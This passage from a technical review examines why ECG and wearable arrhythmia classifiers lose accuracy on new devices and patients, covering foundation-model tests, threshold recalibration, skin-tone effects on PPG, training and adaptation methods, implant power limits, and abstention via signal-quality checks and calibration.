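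The eight models perform similarly on hospital ECGs. On the AliveCor recordings, four labelled nearly everyone as having atrial fibrillation and three labelled nearly no one. Only RELAY's threshold still somewhat distinguished people with atrial fibrillation from those without it, but it raised about 2,970 false alarms while finding 748 of the 758 true cases.

ECG-JEPA most closely matches the bell-curve example. Its AUC for atrial fibrillation on the AliveCor recordings was 87.6%, slightly above RELAY's 86.1%, but its specificity at the old threshold was zero. With the lead-I threshold, it found about 598 of the 758 cases and raised about 960 false alarms, the best balance of any model.

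Most of the other models had also lost the ability to rank recordings by how likely they were to show atrial fibrillation. HuBERT-ECG's AUC for atrial fibrillation was 52.7%, barely better than guessing, so changing its threshold could not have made it useful. ECG-CPC had the highest average AUC of the seven published models on hospital ECGs, but on the AliveCor recordings it would have found only 26.3% of the fibrillation, even with the best possible threshold at 90% specificity. A developer who picked a model by its 12-lead results could not have foreseen this poor performance.

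The lead-I threshold also separates the effect of missing leads from the effect of the device. With this threshold, RELAY's specificity was still only 49.8%, although the researchers had aimed for 90%, so something other than the number of leads was raising its scores. The electrodes, the noise or the patients could be responsible. The negatives in the AliveCor test were all normal rhythms, which should be easier to reject than the varied heart disease in PTB-XL. The test left out the challenge's other 2,694 recordings, which experts had labelled as another rhythm or as too noisy, and which would probably have produced more false alarms.

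### Why the scores moved, and the proposed remedy

Six of the seven published models expect 12 signals. When a device supplies only one, the user has to fill the other 11 inputs, usually with zeros. But a detached electrode also produces a row of zeros, so the model receives the same input for an unrecorded lead and a failed one. Few if any of its training ECGs had 11 flat leads, so its scores can be unpredictable.

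The user also has to choose which of the model's inputs receives the patch's signal. The patch's electrodes do not match any standard lead, so Coppola and colleagues tried every input in turn. HuBERT-ECG's specificity for atrial fibrillation varied from 7.0% to 94.9% depending on the input. The seventh model, ST-MEM, accepts fewer leads, but the user has to specify which ones, and its overall AUC on the patch ranged from 50.0% to 82.0%.

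RELAY cuts each recorded lead into 20 short overlapping pieces, links the pieces in a network, and leaves out any missing lead. It doesn't take lead names as input, so a patch in an unusual place needs no special treatment. The researchers compared versions of RELAY that differed only in how they handled missing leads. Filling those leads with zeros, both in pre-training and in use, lowered the AUC by 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points on a separate development set, and most of the loss came from the filling in use.

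This is good evidence that zeros harm RELAY, but it doesn't prove that they caused the other models' failures, because those models also differ in training data, size and design. RELAY's advantage is smaller for a developer who knows which lead the device records. With the lead-I threshold, RELAY's average of sensitivity and specificity was 73.7%, compared with 79.9% for ECG-JEPA. Coppola and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer will have to recalibrate the threshold on recordings from the device.

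On the patch, RELAY's results look better, but atrial fibrillation accounted for only 4.8% of the valid windows. At that rate, a sensitivity of 94.1% and a specificity of 72.9% give a positive predictive value of about 15%.

### Setting the threshold again

The team can set a threshold for a target specificity with recordings from people who do not have the arrhythmia, and these are easy to find. To fix a specificity of 90% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, it needs about

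0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 864

independent recordings. Measuring sensitivity at the new threshold is harder, because this takes recordings of real arrhythmias from the new device.

The recordings used to set the threshold should come from people like the intended users, since healthy volunteers have few early beats and would make a low threshold look safe. If a team records some patients with the old and new devices at the same time, it can compare the two scores for the same heartbeats, so any difference comes from the device and not the patients.

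A change of patients can reduce a classifier's performance even when the device stays the same. According to *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, ECG models often perform worse when moved from specialist centres to community or screening populations. Their positive predictive value falls sharply in these populations, and they may need recalibration.

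### DeepRhythmAI and the limits of a large study

The largest recent test of a network on long recordings used a single type of recorder. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, evaluated DeepRhythmAI, a group of networks made by the Polish company Medicalgorithmics. They asked whether its findings could go straight to a physician without a technician reading the recording first, in which case no one would see most of the signal.

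The study covered 14,606 US patients who had worn the company's PocketECG recorder for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. Technicians had labelled every beat for clinical use, with the help of older software. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings, which were all new to it, and compared how often each method missed a critical arrhythmia. A result counted as a miss only if the method detected no episodes of that arrhythmia in the patient's whole recording, which is close to what matters for a diagnosis.

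DeepRhythmAI missed 3.2 critical arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed 44.3. Across the whole group, that would be about 47 misses for DeepRhythmAI and 647 for the technicians. The technicians' risk of a miss relative to DeepRhythmAI's grew with the length of the recording, from about 8 times as high for recordings of one or two days to 18 times for those of eight days or more.

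The network also raised more false alarms, about 12 per 1,000 patient-days against 5 for the technicians. This works out at one in every 6 recordings against one in every 14. These figures come from a secondary analysis that did not count confusing one critical arrhythmia with another as an error, and the ranges around them are wide. The cost varied greatly between arrhythmias:

| Arrhythmia | Sensitivity: network | Sensitivity: technicians | Positive predictive value: network | Positive predictive value: technicians |
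|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 s or longer | 99.1% | 90.5% | 82.3% | 88.9% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 s or longer | 98.0% | 64.4% | 27.2% | 67.7% |
| Asystole, 3.5 s or longer | 100% | 80.6% | 65.7% | 91.2% |
| Complete block between atria and ventricles | 96.4% | 52.6% | 51.2% | 76.3% |

The network detected more cases of atrial fibrillation with little downside, but nearly three in four of its ventricular tachycardia detections were wrong, so a physician would have to reject most of them.

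The reference standard was strong for the episodes it covered. Seventeen panels of three experts, mostly cardiologists, labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing what the network or the technicians had found. But for the arrhythmias, the researchers selected only strips that the network or the technicians had flagged, so the comparison left out any arrhythmia that both had missed.

If the two methods missed events independently, both would have missed only about 0.3% of arrhythmias. But noise makes an arrhythmia harder for either method to detect, so the true share is probably higher. This would lower both sensitivities but, as Johnson and colleagues point out, would not change which is higher. The technicians might also have done better with newer software.

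Lund University lists three Swedish funders, the Society for Medical Research, the Research Council and the Heart-Lung Foundation, and discloses that Johnson has received consulting fees from Medicalgorithmics. At least one author is also affiliated with the company, although the steering group met without its employees. On its product page, *DRAI (DeepRhythmAI)*, Medicalgorithmics describes the performance as "independently proven", which overstates the study's independence from the company.

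The same page offers the software for use with other companies' devices. The study can't support that use, because every recording came from PocketECG, which measures leads II and III at 300 samples a second. DeepRhythmAI resamples other signals to 300 Hz and rescales their voltage, but this does not correct for differently placed electrodes or a filter that changes the shape of the beats. Johnson and colleagues warn that the model may perform differently on other signals. A clinic that uses another maker's patch would need a new test with that patch, and should not assume that the same threshold will work, given the results for the eight foundation models.

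Software that accepts data from any recorder needs to be tested on data from several. Kontou, Miroshnikova and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis*, describe a cloud platform intended to be independent of hardware. They split their data by patient but report results only on internal datasets, which do not test that independence.

### What changes the signal on a watch

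With the PPG, a new device can mean a different colour of light, a different distance between light and detector, or a looser strap. A simple description of the light that the detector receives is

R = L × (1 + a × p) + e,

where L is the steady amount of light that returns from the skin, p is the pulse wave, a is the small fraction by which the pulse changes the light, and e is the electronic noise of the sensor.

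Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs some of the light on its way in and out. If it halves L, the pulse wave in the signal also halves but the electronic noise does not, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 6 dB. A brighter light or a larger detector can make up for this, but usually drains the battery faster or takes up more space.

Motion and fit change L itself from moment to moment. If the pulse alters the returned light by 1% and a turn of the wrist alters it by 5%, the artefact is five times as large as the pulse on any skin, and a brighter light enlarges both. A loose watch moves more and lets in daylight, while a very tight one presses blood out of the tissue. *Consumer Smartwatch Technology in Health and Performance Research*, a review from July 2026, reports that tattoos and hair interfere with the light and that the measured pulse rate lags behind the heart's electrical activity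 when exercise intensity changes.

Reviews disagree about which colour of light impairs heart-rate measurement in darker skin. The July review links melanin to a weaker pulse signal with green light, which watches commonly use for heart rate, and to errors in blood-oxygen readings with red and infrared light. *Can consumer wearables support outpatient health monitoring*, a June 2026 overview of earlier reviews, attributes the loss of heart-rate accuracy in darker skin to red light. The July review's account fits the physics better, because melanin absorbs green light more strongly than red.

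### Accurate readings and missing ones

An average error can hide a difference between groups, as an experiment with three optical devices shows. *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality* measured heart rate at rest, during exercise and in recovery, and graded skin colour with an instrument instead of by eye. Skin colour did not predict the size of the error for the Apple and Garmin watches. It did for an armband made by SlateSafety, but the effect was only about one beat per minute.

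People with dark skin nevertheless had more unexplained missing data with the Apple and SlateSafety devices, and more outliers with all three. A device that discards weak signals would produce this pattern, since the remaining readings are accurate. The study measured heart rate, which a watch can average over many beats. An atrial fibrillation detector needs the timing of each beat, so weak signals could affect it more.

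Much less is known about whether skin tone affects the detection of atrial fibrillation. *Photoplethysmography in Diverse Skin Tones*, a 2025 review, found only 23 suitable studies of smartwatch readings of any kind over eight years. The overview of reviews rates Apple Watches as the most consistently accurate for atrial fibrillation, but if the volunteers were mostly light-skinned, this would not show whether the watches are as accurate for people with darker skin.

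Results also vary between brands. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Smartwatches in the Detection of Atrial Fibrillation*, found a pooled specificity of about 96%.

| Watch | Specificity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Amazfit | 98.9% | 94.6–99.8 |
| Apple | 97.0% | 93.2–98.7 |
| Samsung | 95.8% | 91.3–98.0 |
| Withings | 95.0% | 84.3–98.6 |
| Seiko Epson | 90.6% | 86.2–94.0 |
| Garmin | 88.2% | 78.1–94.7 |
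| Fitbit | 79.3% | 71.6–85.7 |

The table is a poor guide to which watch to buy. For the brands with several studies, chance did not explain 87 to 99% of the variation between studies, so the patients and methods probably mattered as much as the watch. The Garmin and Fitbit figures appear to come from one study each, and Garmin's is consistent with 60 correct results in 68 people. A result for a watch's PPG also does not apply to its ECG.

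### Counting the unreadable recordings

A specificity of 96% does not reveal how many recordings the watch failed to classify. Suppose 200 people with atrial fibrillation each take one reading. The watch cannot read 40 of them and recognizes fibrillation in 152 of the remaining 160. Its sensitivity is 95% if the researchers leave out the unreadable recordings, but 76% if they count every person who took a reading. In general,

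sensitivity among all = share of readable recordings × sensitivity among readable recordings.

The best published evidence on watches is weakest on how often each watch would give a wearer no result. The pooled specificities and the brand comparison do not show this, and neither does the heart-rate experiment, which did not test for atrial fibrillation. To find out, a buyer or regulator would need the original studies' counts of people enrolled, recordings attempted and recordings classified.

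The share of unreadable recordings matters most when it differs between groups. If, for illustration, a watch cannot read 10% of recordings from people with light skin and 30% from people with dark skin, but has a sensitivity of 95% on the rest in both groups, the published sensitivity will look identical. A single reading would detect fibrillation in 85.5% of affected people in the first group and 66.5% in the second. The larger amount of missing data in the experiment makes such a gap plausible.

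Repeated readings can narrow the gap if failures happen by chance, such as from arm movement, but they help much less if a person's signal is always too weak. A validation study should therefore also report how many people never obtained a readable recording, separately for each skin-tone group and watch model.

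## Training and adapting the model to lose less

Resetting the operating threshold is enough only if the classifier still ranks recordings well. Otherwise, the team has to change the model itself. The methods for doing this need different data and rest on different assumptions.

| Method | Data it needs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adding noise during training | Recorded noise | Noise in use resembles the recorded noise |
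| Training on many devices and hospitals | Labelled recordings from each | The new device differs from these no more than they differ from each other |
| Penalizing device-specific features | The same, with the source of each recording | What the devices have in common is enough to identify the rhythm |
| Pretraining on unlabelled ECGs | Often hundreds of thousands of recordings | Patterns in those ECGs also occur in the device's signal |
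| Fine-tuning on the new device | Some labelled recordings from it | The sample covers the rhythms and patients the device will meet |
| Adapting to one patient | That patient's recordings | The patient's signal stays much the same |

### Adding noise during training

Augmentation means training on altered copies of the recordings as well as the originals. If the team adds noise to an ECG and keeps the label, training penalizes the network whenever the noise changes its classification. The team can also imitate a different device by resampling the recording, changing the filter or clipping the signal at the amplifier's limits.

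The label must still be true of the altered copy. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB, the noise has ten times the power of the heart signal and may hide every P wave. If the label depends on P waves, the network can learn little from such a copy except how common the label is, so it is safer to label the copy as unreadable.

The team should also add the same noise to every class. If it adds muscle noise only to normal rhythms, to reduce false alarms, the network can learn that muscle noise means a normal rhythm and then miss fibrillation in a patient whose muscles are tense.

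### Pretraining on damaged ECGs

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *TolerantECG*, combined augmentation with pretraining, in which a network first learns from recordings without expert labels. They used about 800,000 twelve-lead ECGs from nearly 160,000 patients, with machine-generated reports. Their method trains one network, the student, to match the outputs of two others with the same structure, the teachers. One teacher specializes in missing leads and the other in noise. Training repeats these steps:

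1. Take a batch of ECGs. The student converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a language model does the same for a text description of it.
2. On even-numbered rounds, make ten copies of each ECG with some leads set to zero. Eight copies keep one to six leads, and two keep six to twelve. On odd-numbered rounds, make eight copies with noise at −10 to 0 dB and two mild ones, which are the original and a filtered version.
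3. Give all ten copies to the student, but only the two mild ones to the teacher for that kind of damage.
4. Calculate the loss. One part compares the student's output p for each copy with the teacher's output q for a different, mild copy, using −Σ q(k) × log p(k), which is smallest when the two agree. The other part grows when an ECG's embedding lies closer to another ECG's text than to its own.
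5. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the loss.
6. Move that teacher's weights slightly towards the student's.

The student learns to extract from a damaged ECG what the teacher extracts from a good one. Updating the teachers in alternate rounds keeps them from becoming identical.

The researchers then added a classification layer and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled PTB-XL recordings, including damaged copies. They fine-tuned the competing models the same way. The table compares TolerantECG with the strongest competitor, ECG-FM, a larger pretrained model designed to cope with missing leads. Average precision is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity.

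| Test recordings | AUC, all 71 labels: TolerantECG | AUC, all 71 labels: ECG-FM | Average precision, 12 rhythm labels: TolerantECG | Average precision, 12 rhythm labels: ECG-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.5% | 87.4% | 53.0% | 60.1% |
| Missing leads | 90.3% | 87.0% | 52.9% | 58.5% |
| Noisy | 91.2% | 86.9% | 55.6% | 52.4% |
| Both | 89.3% | 86.1% | 50.8% | 52.7% |

Noise lowered TolerantECG's AUC by only 0.3 percentage points, but this was a mild test for a heart device. Each lead had about a 50% chance of receiving noise, so on average six of the 12 leads stayed clean. In a device with one lead, noise on that lead leaves no clean signal. The training and test noise also came from the same small database, which contains only three types of noise.

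On the rhythm labels, which matter most here, ECG-FM had the higher average precision in three of the four conditions. TolerantECG scored higher with noise than without it. Noise is unlikely to make rhythms easier to recognize, so differences of two or three points in these columns may be due to chance.

The researchers also fine-tuned the model on the two-lead recordings of the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, where noise lowered its AUC from 99.4% to 98.9%. They cut the 48 recordings into ten-second clips and do not mention keeping clips from the same patient out of both the training and test data, so both figures may be too high.

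Pretraining on a large collection does not by itself prepare a model for new hardware. Most of the pretrained models that Coppola and colleagues tested failed on a handheld recorder.

### Many devices, and penalties for recognizing them

Training on recordings from several devices makes the marks that any one device leaves on the signal less useful as a shortcut, provided that each device supplies examples of every rhythm. Adding more recordings would not help if all the examples of T-wave oversensing still came from one maker.

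The share of training recordings from each device maker also matters. Suppose 90% come from maker A and 5% each from B and C, and a network misclassifies 2% of A's recordings and 20% of the others. Its overall error is 3.8%, and improving on B and C can lower that by at most 2 percentage points. If the team draws equally from all three makers, the same network has an average error of 14%, nearly all of it from B and C.

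A penalty goes further and discourages internal features that differ between devices. The quantity that training minimizes becomes

classification loss + λ × difference between devices,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One common measure of the difference, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the average features from two devices after a transformation that can also capture differences in their spread. Another method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), favours features for which the same final layer works best on every device.

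These penalties can remove useful information. Suppose 20% of the episodes from one device show atrial fibrillation but only 2% from another, and a feature equals 1 for fibrillation and 0 otherwise. The feature then averages 0.20 on the first device and 0.02 on the second. An MMD penalty pushes the network to shrink this gap by weakening the feature, even though the gap comes from the mix of rhythms and the feature is useful for detecting fibrillation. Drawing the same mix of rhythms from each device avoids the problem.

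The benefits can be small even when a penalty works. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026) compares these methods on classifying sleep stages, not heart rhythms. When the researchers left out each training source in turn, accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 75.0% with MMD and 70.9% with IRM. On six further datasets, the averages were 78.8%, 79.3% and 76.6% respectively. MMD's half-point gain on those datasets is smaller than the variation between training runs.

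### Separating the heartbeat from its background

*Causal Physiological Representation Learning for Robust ECG Analysis under Distribution Shifts* (Jia and Liao, 2025) describes a network designed to separate heart signal from artefact. One part encodes the P wave, QRS complex and T wave, which a mask marks in the signal, and another encodes the background. During training, Jia and Liao combine the heartbeat features of one ECG with the background of another, and penalize the network if the heartbeat features change. They also train it to keep those features stable under small perturbations calculated to mislead it.

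Tests on such crafted perturbations gave different results from tests on ECGs from the Chapman-Shaoxing collection. The table shows F1 scores for an ordinary network and the causal one, both of which were trained on PTB-XL and not on Chapman-Shaoxing.

| Test | Ordinary network | Causal network |
|---|---|---|
| PTB-XL, unchanged | 0.796 | 0.793 |
| PTB-XL, crafted perturbations | 0.532 | 0.632 |
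| Other source, unchanged | 0.546 | 0.541 |
| Other source, crafted perturbations | 0.392 | 0.437 |

The causal network resisted crafted perturbations better than the ordinary network, but a network trained directly against the same attack did better still, scoring 0.712. On unchanged ECGs from the other source, the causal network's performance fell as much as the ordinary network's. The causal method therefore offers some protection against an attacker, but this experiment gives no reason to expect better results at a new hospital.

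The mask also limits which rhythms the method could work on. Ventricular fibrillation has no P, QRS or T waves to mark. In atrial fibrillation, fine atrial waves continue between beats, so a mask limited to the usual waves would label part of the evidence as background.

### Fine-tuning on a little data from the new device

If the team has some labelled recordings from the new device, it can continue training the existing network on them. *FADE* (2025) shows an ECG forecasting model that predicted an extra heartbeat in a signal from an unfamiliar source but no longer did so after fine-tuning. However, a large network may overfit a small sample and stop recognizing rare rhythms. A common precaution is to freeze the weights of the early layers and train only the later ones.

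ADAPTOOD, the system built by Vavaroutas and colleagues, chooses the number of layers from the size of the shift. It reduces each signal to a single number and calculates two distances between the old and new data, called the Hellinger and Mahalanobis distances. It divides each by 10 and averages them to get D. For a network with L layers, the number to train is

½ × [(1 − D) × L + L × e^(−αD)],

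counted back from the output, where α sets how fast the second term falls. With ten layers and α = 1, a mild shift of D = 0.1 leaves nine layers trainable, and a severe one of D = 0.8 leaves three.

The formula thus trains fewer layers as the shift grows, although the paper describes more extensive fine-tuning for unfamiliar data. The Hellinger distance also can't exceed 1 in its usual form, so after the division and averaging it can add at most 0.05 to D. D therefore depends almost entirely on the other distance.

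ADAPTOOD also uses low-rank adaptation, which freezes a table of weights and learns a correction to it as the product of two thinner tables. A 256-by-256 table has 65,536 weights, but a rank-4 correction has only 2 × 256 × 4 = 2,048. Finally, the system tries ten combinations of training settings and keeps the best.

The researchers pretrained a network to detect atrial fibrillation in single-lead ECGs, then fine-tuned it on small samples from five other sources. The table gives accuracy.

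| New task | Best alternative | ADAPTOOD | ADAPTOOD without the search for settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal, MIT-BIH | 94.0% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Healthy or not, PTB database | 87.5% | 92.2% | 88.2% |
| Adult or newborn, ECG | 88.2% | 94.2% | 91.3% |
| Adult or newborn, PPG | 94.5% | 97.5% | 95.3% |
| Healthy or not, 12-lead ECG | 89.4% | 92.2% | 90.6% |

The lead over the best alternative is 1.3 to 6.0 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 7% is over a weaker alternative. Without the search for settings, the lead shrinks to between 0.5 and 3.1 points, so tuning may explain much of it.

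The tasks are also weak evidence of how well a network would detect arrhythmias on a new device. Newborns' hearts beat much faster than adults', so heart rate alone could separate many of the recordings. On the 12-lead ECGs, ADAPTOOD missed more than a third of the abnormal recordings (sensitivity 64.1%) despite an accuracy of 92.2%. A team that fine-tunes a network for a new device should measure its sensitivity for each arrhythmia on that device, then repeat the tests on the old device in case fine-tuning has made the network less accurate there.

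### Adapting to one patient

Jia and colleagues adapted a network to individual patients in their 2020 study of ventricular arrhythmias. They trained a general network on public ECGs, then retrained it using paired skin ECGs and electrograms from another collection. The network classified the signal in two-second windows, and four positive windows in a row counted as a rhythm that needs a shock.

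Retraining the general network on one third of the paired data raised its F1 score from 0.831 to 0.950, and retraining on two thirds raised it to 0.975. A simulated conventional detector, with its rate limits tuned for each patient, scored 0.925. The reported 6.6% reduction in inappropriate shocks is the difference in specificity between this detector (90.8%) and the adapted network (97.4%).

The researchers divided each arrhythmia into thirds and tested on the held-out third, so the network had already trained on other seconds of the same tachycardia. The general network had also never trained on electrograms, so part of the gain came from adapting to a new kind of signal. To find out whether adaptation helps with a patient's next arrhythmia, a team would have to retrain the network on that patient's earlier events and test it on later ones.

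At the rate of appropriate shocks in the Copenhagen registry, a typical patient's recordings would contain only harmless rhythms for years. A network retrained on those recordings alone could learn to classify every rhythm as harmless.

### How a model learns its own errors

Expert labels are slow and expensive, so some methods adapt a network to unlabelled signals while it is in use. Kim (2026), in *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, tested several of these methods on 3.6 million heartbeats from 493 people who wore a chest patch. Each method adapted the network to the first five minutes of a recording, and the network then classified the rest. The score is the average F1 for early beats that start above the ventricles and those that start in them.

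| Method | What it changes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 34.5% |
| AdaBN | The averages and spreads used to rescale values inside the network | 24.7% |
| Tent | The same, plus scaling weights, to make the answers more confident | 28.3% |
| T3A | A template for each type of beat, using the network's own labels | 25.6% |
| Kim's method | Two of the four templates, using only beats that look normal | 48.7% |

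All three established adaptation methods made the network worse. Kim had trained it on equal numbers of four beat types, but 98.6% of the beats used for adaptation were normal. AdaBN recalculates the network's internal averages from those beats, which probably makes a slightly unusual normal beat stand out more. With AdaBN, the network found 92.0% of the early ventricular beats, but only 14.4% of the beats it labelled ventricular were ventricular.

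Tent trains the network to make confident predictions, whether or not they are correct. If the network gives a normal beat a 60% probability of being ventricular, raising that probability to 100% lowers Tent's loss as much as classifying the beat as normal with 100% probability.

T3A moves each template towards the beats that the network has assigned to it. A simplified example shows how this feeds back. Suppose the network gives each beat a value, normal beats are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.75, and early beats centre on 3. The templates are at 0 and 3, so the boundary is 1.5, and 2.3% of normal beats fall on the wrong side, with an average value of about 1.8. If one beat in 200 is early, the network labels about five normal beats as early for each real one. Averaging them moves the template to

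(5 × 1.8 + 1 × 3) / 6 = 2.0.

The boundary drops to 1.0, which puts about 9% of normal beats on the wrong side. The next update uses these worse labels. T3A keeps only confident answers, which slows this drift but does not stop it when the confident answers are wrong. In Kim's test, T3A's positive predictive value for early beats from above the ventricles was 5.6%, compared with 16.6% without adaptation.

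Kim's own method avoids uncertain labels by selecting beats that are almost certainly normal. It measures how they differ from the normal beats in the training data, then applies the same correction to the templates for normal beats and for early beats from above the ventricles. Both usually spread through the ventricles along the same route, so an unusual electrode position should distort them similarly. Ventricular beats take another route, so the method leaves their template unchanged.

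False ventricular alarms fell from 41.1 to 13.2 per hour. That still averages more than 300 a day, although half of the recordings had 1.23 per hour or fewer. Of the 451 patients with scores both before and after, 272 improved, 92 stayed the same and 87 got worse. Kim works for the company HUINNO, but fixed the method before testing it once on these patients, so the result is more credible than a comparison tuned on the test data. However, the result comes from one type of patch and excludes the quarter of beats that the dataset marks as unclassified.

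Without labels, a maker can't tell which patients belong to the 87. But it can run the original model alongside the adapted one, have an expert review cases where they disagree, and return to the original if the adapted model is wrong more often.

### What fits in an implant

An implant has little power or memory for these methods. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* gives a typical ICD lifetime of five to eight years and puts the current available to the detector at 10 to 100 microamperes (µA). In the 2022 contest, more than 150 teams designed classifiers for a small processor board with 256 KiB of permanent memory. The contest used more than 38,000 five-second electrogram segments from 90 people, and the organizers kept the segments from 14 of them for a hidden test.

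Memory turned out to be the easier limit. The winning network has one convolutional layer, with three filters that each cover 85 samples and move 32 samples at a time, followed by layers of 20 and 10 units. Assuming no padding and two outputs, a five-second signal of 1,250 samples gives 37 positions per filter, or 111 values, and the number of weights is

- 3 × 85 + 3 = 258 in the convolutional layer
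- 111 × 20 + 20 = 2,240 in the next
- 20 × 10 + 10 = 210 in the next
- 10 × 2 + 2 = 22 in the output.

These 2,730 weights take up about 10.7 KiB as 32-bit numbers and 2.7 KiB as 8-bit numbers. The smallest fine-tuned ADAPTOOD model needs 8.61 MB, about 34 times the board's permanent memory.

Energy is a tighter limit. The average current is

power while running × running time / (time between decisions × battery voltage).

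Jia and colleagues' network took 31 milliseconds for each two-second window on a processor that they limit to 10 milliwatts (mW). The following budget assumes a 3-volt battery.

| Load | Power | Running time | Average current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 network, on every window | 10 mW | 31 ms every 2 s | 52 µA |
| 2020 network, on 1% of windows | 10 mW | 31 ms every 200 s | 0.5 µA |
| Contest decision tree | 30 mW | 0.22 ms every 5 s | 0.4 µA |
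| Contest board, idle | 1.5 mW | Always | 500 µA |

Running the 2020 network continuously would take about half of the highest allowance, or 3.6 ampere-hours over eight years, not counting the amplifier or any radio transmission. Running it only when a simple rule detects a fast heart rate makes its power consumption negligible. The contest board draws five times the highest allowance even when idle, so a real implant would need a different processor, however fast the classifier is.

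The contest's results also show how a simpler classifier can harm the patient. The third-placed team used a decision tree that counted peaks in the signal and took up only 11.18 KiB, including its program. It recognized only about half of the fast rhythms from above the ventricles as harmless, while the most accurate network recognized 92.3%. These rhythms are a major cause of inappropriate shocks. The tree still came third because speed and memory were worth up to 40 of the 140 points. Even the most accurate network's result comes from 14 people and one lead position, so it can't show how the network would perform on another maker's ICD.

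Lower arithmetic precision saves memory and energy but can lose detail in small signals. If an 8-bit number has to cover −20 to 20 mV, each step is about 0.16 mV, so fibrillation waves of 0.2 mV span little more than one step. *ECG-LDC* (Tran, Tran and Do, 2026) goes further, using binary values, and reports 97.18% accuracy with 3.86 kB of memory, but a device maker would also need to know the sensitivity for each rhythm.

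A maker can replace a network on its server within hours, but changing the software in thousands of implants may require clinic visits, and only surgery can replace a processor that turns out to be too small. Jia and colleagues note that clinics typically reprogram ICDs at follow-ups three to six months apart. The difficulty of changing an implant favours a small, fixed network there, with larger or adaptive models on the server, where the maker can test each new version and obtain any required approval before release.

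## Letting the classifier decline to answer

A classifier normally assigns one of its classes to every signal, even to mains interference or a rhythm missing from its training data. With abstention, it can instead decline to answer, and the case goes to a person or a simpler rule. The team has to decide which signals the classifier should refuse and what the device does after a refusal.

### Checking signal quality first

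A signal-quality check rejects noisy recordings before they reach the classifier. Sološenko and colleagues, for example, compare each pulse with a template, count it as usable if the correlation is at least 0.7, and calculate the usable share of the recording. A team can reject recordings in which that share is too low.

Han, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection*, use a network that learns only what clean ECGs look like:

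1. Turn clean ECGs into pictures of frequency against time, add random noise, and train the network to remove it.
2. Turn a new recording into the same kind of picture, add a little random noise, and let the network clean it.
3. Compare the result with the original picture. The network restores something close to a clean ECG, so the two differ most when the recording was noisy.

The score is 10 × log10(R² / E), where R is the range of values in the picture and E is the mean squared difference. Han and colleagues suggest that a score below about 24 decibels marks a badly degraded recording. At 24 decibels, the typical difference is about 6% of the range.

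Methods were compared by how far the scores of clean recordings would have to move, on average, to match those of noisy ones. Over five tests, the best method averaged 1.308 standard deviations and the next best 0.884. The best method barely separated baseline drift from clean signal, probably because the images it uses leave out frequencies below 0.5 Hz. It can also miss short artefacts. For example, one ten-second recording scored 26.4 overall but 22.1 in its noisy part.

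A quality check can also mistake disease for noise. In *Wearable ECG Quality Assessment*, Mao, Weisbjerg and Puthusserypady (2026) describe a network trained in a 2022 bachelor project to label ten-second wearable ECGs as clean or noisy. On recordings that two cardiologists labelled, it caught 215 of 221 noisy ones and wrongly rejected 128 of 1,381 readable ones. They then ran it on a hospital collection in which every ECG was clean.

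| Rhythm | Recordings | Passed as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal sinus rhythm | 1,826 | 91.0% |
| Fast sinus rhythm | 1,568 | 83.2% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,780 | 65.8% |
| Atrial flutter | 445 | 62.9% |
| Other fast rhythms from above the ventricles | 587 | 58.8% |

The check rejected a third of the atrial fibrillation recordings, although they were readable. If 5% of a group's recordings showed atrial fibrillation and the rest showed normal rhythm, about 17% of the rejected recordings would show atrial fibrillation. A shortage of atrial fibrillation in the training data can't easily explain these rejections, since 21 of the 24 people in the training collection had the condition. The cause may be the training labels, which came from decision rules and template matching and could have taught the network to treat unusual beats as noise.

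The network does not receive the wearer's posture or activity, although the project's title includes "context-awareness". The researchers compared posture and activity with the network's answers afterwards, for three days of one patient's recordings. Being upright was the most common context for both noisy and clean signals.

Han and colleagues found a similar bias, with clean ECGs that showed abnormalities scoring worse than clean normal ones. *Investigating the Generalizability of ECG Noise Detection Across Diverse Data Sources* (2025), by Kalpande, Sahu and Lone, reports a noise detector that stayed accurate on datasets it had not trained on, which is encouraging for use on new devices. But the detector relies on heart rate variability, which atrial fibrillation also changes, so a team should count the detector's refusals separately for each rhythm.

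### What a confidence of 95% means

The simplest way to let a classifier abstain is to have it answer only when its highest class probability reaches a set threshold, as in the 95% rule that van Krimpen and colleagues applied to atrial episodes. This works as intended only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the answers given with 95% confidence are correct.

A common measure is the expected calibration error, which *Project Hermes* (2026) uses for a wearable health system. The tester sorts the answers into groups by confidence and calculates

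Σ (share of answers in the group) × |share correct − average confidence|.

The following invented figures describe one network on two devices.

| Confidence | Share of episodes | Correct on device A | Correct on device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 30% | 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 50% | 95% | 80% |

The network's calibration error is zero on device A and 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.125 on device B, where the network is overconfident at every confidence level. The clinic can use the same figures to see what it gains by letting the network decline to classify doubtful episodes.

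| Minimum confidence | Share answered | Errors among answers, device A | Errors among answers, device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16.5% | 29% |
| 80% | 80% | 10.6% | 24% |
| 95% | 50% | 5% | 20% |

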